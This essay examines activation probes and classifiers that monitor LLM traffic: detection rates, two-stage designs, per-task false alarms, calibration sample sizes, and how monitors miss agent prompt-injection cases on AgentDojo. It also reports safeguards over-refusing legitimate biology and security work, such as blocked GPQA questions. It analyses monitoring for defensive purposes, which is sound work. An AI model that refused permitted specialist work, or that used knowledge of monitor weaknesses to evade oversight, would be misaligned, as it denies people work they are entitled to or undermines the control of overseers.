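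In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) trained probes on Llama 3.3 70B to detect conversations in which a mistake could cause serious harm, including requests for medical or financial advice. They removed training examples that depended too much on words such as "emergency" or "trivial". One probe still classified a question about collecting a food delivery through "emergency exit doors" as high-stakes. When they deleted "emergency", it classified the question as low-stakes.

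Across six test datasets, these probes had an average AUROC above 0.91. But with false alarms limited to 1%, the best probe detected 43% of high-stakes conversations, compared with 55% for the best language model. McKenzie and colleagues sent the cases on which the probe was least certain to a language model and averaged the two scores. The combined system outperformed the probe alone, even when the language model was weaker than the probe. With a fine-tuned 8-billion-parameter model reading only 40% of the cases, the combined system performed as well as that model did when it read all of them.

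This two-stage design would need adjusting for real traffic. It treats the scores closest to the median as the most uncertain, which works when half of the test examples are high-stakes. If high-stakes conversations are rare, the median score belongs to a plainly harmless conversation, and the uncertain cases have scores near the top of the range.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* reports results on live traffic. Throughout December 2025, Anthropic ran a two-stage system alongside Claude Sonnet 4.5 to record what it would have blocked. A probe monitored every exchange and escalated about 5.5% of them to a separate classifier. The system then combined the two scores:

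z = 0.55·z_probe + 0.45·z_classifier

The system would have refused 0.05% of requests, or 500 in a million exchanges. The probe would have escalated about 55,000 of the million, so blocking everything it flagged would have produced 110 times as many refusals. The paper doesn't report how many of the refused requests were harmful, so the false-alarm rate is unknown.

The paper compares the 0.05% rate with 0.38% for the first Constitutional Classifiers, from January 2025. But it also lists a rate of 0.073% for its own version of that older design, so the new architecture explains only a small part of the improvement. In a separate test, the probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the external classifiers did, though the paper gives no figures. This would be expected if the probe responds partly to the subject of a request. The probe and the small classifier still worked well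 together, because their errors were less correlated than those of two external classifiers.

### Alarm rates in use

A low false-alarm rate on individual texts can become a high one for a whole task. If a harmless task gives a monitor n independent chances to raise an alarm, each with probability f, the chance of at least one alarm is

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

If each check of a harmless text has an independent 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one is 40% over ten checks and 64% over twenty. It is lower if the same harmless texts tend to set off the monitor repeatedly. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, argues that developers should therefore measure false alarms per task, since that is how users experience them. A single task can involve many checks. Anthropic says that its checks on Claude Opus 5 cover everything the model reads, including files, web search results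 and memory, so a document can set off an alarm even if the user's message is innocuous.

Gao tested how well monitors with high AUROCs work once a threshold is fixed. A monitor combining activations with text had an AUROC of 0.957 on high-stakes inputs from the benchmark that McKenzie and colleagues built. With a threshold meant to keep false alarms below 5%, it detected 64% of those inputs. It missed so many partly because there were only 69 harmless examples for calibration. With so few, Gao's cautious rule required a threshold at the highest of their scores, and the actual false-alarm rate was 0.7%.

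The results were worse for agents that read malicious instructions in AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated tasks. Gao counted ten attempts at a task as one case. A probe with an AUROC of 0.922 on individual attempts detected none of the 38 cases with an unsafe attempt when its threshold was set for 5% false alarms. For three other monitors, thresholds meant to allow 10% false alarms produced 19–20% on the test tasks. These tasks came from the same benchmark as the calibration data, so a threshold can fail even when the monitor stays in the same product. The test was small, with two fewer unsafe cases than Gao's planned minimum of 40.

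Gao also gives the smallest number m of independent harmless examples that can support a limit α on false alarms, with a chance of at most δ that the true rate is higher:

m ≥ ln δ / ln(1 − α)

Showing with 95% confidence that the false-alarm rate is below 5% requires 59 benign examples with no false alarms. A limit of 1% requires 299, and 0.1% requires 2,995. In the first illustration, half of the alerts would be real only at a rate of 0.0095%, which would require about 31,500 examples. The examples must also come from the people the limit is meant to protect. Thousands of ordinary chats can support a limit for the average user, but not for toxicologists.

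### Blocked biology and security work

Some false alarms are deliberate. Anthropic (2026) describes Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 as two configurations of the same model. Fable 5, which is for general use, has extra safeguards that block tasks in high-risk areas such as biology and cybersecurity. Anthropic says it set Fable 5's classifiers to trigger on many requests it knew were probably harmless. It calls this a "safety margin" and made it much larger than for any earlier model.

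Anthropic doesn't say whether Fable 5's classifiers read activations, so the classifiers' false alarms are not evidence about hidden states. But Anthropic has used probes for the same purpose in Claude Mythos Preview. According to *Section 3*, a third-party summary of that model's system card, the probes monitored three categories of cybersecurity use, from activity with almost no benign purpose to ordinary dual-use work.

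Anthropic sorts cybersecurity requests to Fable 5 into four categories: prohibited, high-risk dual use, low-risk dual use and benign. The benign category includes secure coding, incident response and reverse engineering of malware, and Anthropic doesn't intend to block these. But The Context (2026) reports security specialist Matt Suiche's complaint that just asking for "secure code" made the system switch to a weaker model. Suiche said the trigger "seems to be keyword based". That may be right, but a classifier with a very wide safety margin could look the same to a user.

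Anthropic initially blocked almost all biology requests to Fable 5. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that this allowed the company to release the model for other uses while it refined the classifier. In August 2026, Anthropic reported that about 85% fewer biology requests were diverted to a weaker model after it rewrote the classifier's rules to describe harmless uses in more detail and retrained it. Most of the original blocks were therefore avoidable. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design were among those still blocked, so Fable 5 still wasn't usable for professional biology research or drug development.

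Averages hide this difference between ordinary users and specialists. Tech Jacks Solutions cites an early figure from Anthropic that fewer than 5% of Fable 5 sessions triggered a switch to another model. But *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that Fable 5's score on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, fell from 93.18% to 55.56% when the testers counted refusals as failures. The safeguards must therefore have stopped more than a third of the questions. By September 2026, Anthropic listed biology, but not cybersecurity, among the categories with its lowest false-positive rates.

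### What the remedies can't fix

Developers can train a probe on hard negatives from their own traffic, and a few examples may be enough to help. McKenzie and colleagues raised their average AUROC from 0.91 to 0.94 with 32 labelled examples from the intended setting, and to above 0.97 with 256. But these examples may not help with subjects they don't cover. Kale and Vishwanath found that each kind of negative mostly corrected its own kind of false alarm. Somebody also has to label the examples correctly, and a log of requests to write exploits often won't record who had permission.

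A second stage helps only if it is better at telling legitimate from harmful work on the same subject. In the earlier illustration, the probe raised 14,000 false alarms for specialists and 980 for everyone else. If the second stage clears 95% of each group's false alarms, 700 and 49 remain. If it clears 95% of everyone else's but only half of the specialists', 7,000 and 49 remain. The total falls by about half, but 99% of the remaining false alarms fall on specialists. The second stage also can't catch attacks that the probe has cleared, and Karne found that different monitors tend to miss the same requests.

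Operators can set the threshold to suit a product's intended users, for example by raising it for a tool sold to security companies. Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but misses more attacks, and it doesn't make the probe any better at ranking harmful requests above harmless ones. When Kramár and colleagues gave missed attacks less weight, false alarms on harmless security questions fell from 6.7% to 2.0%, but the share of short attacks that the probe missed rose from 8.6% to 16.7%. For a general chatbot, no single threshold suits both specialists and everyone else.

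Verified information about the user can provide context missing from the request, as in the Cyber Verification Program described earlier. Anthropic says that without verification, its safeguards may interrupt work such as malware analysis. A similar Life Sciences Verification Program covers biology. For accounts in general, Anthropic also uses "trust signals" to reduce false alarms. These are less intrusive than verification but presumably less reliable.

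However, verifying users doesn't improve the probe. Anthropic warns that its classifiers may still block permitted work by verified users. A verified penetration tester may not have permission to test a particular server, and a verified person can misuse their access or lose control of their account. Students and independent researchers may have legitimate questions but no employer to vouch for them. None of these remedies reliably stops people who disguise harmful requests.
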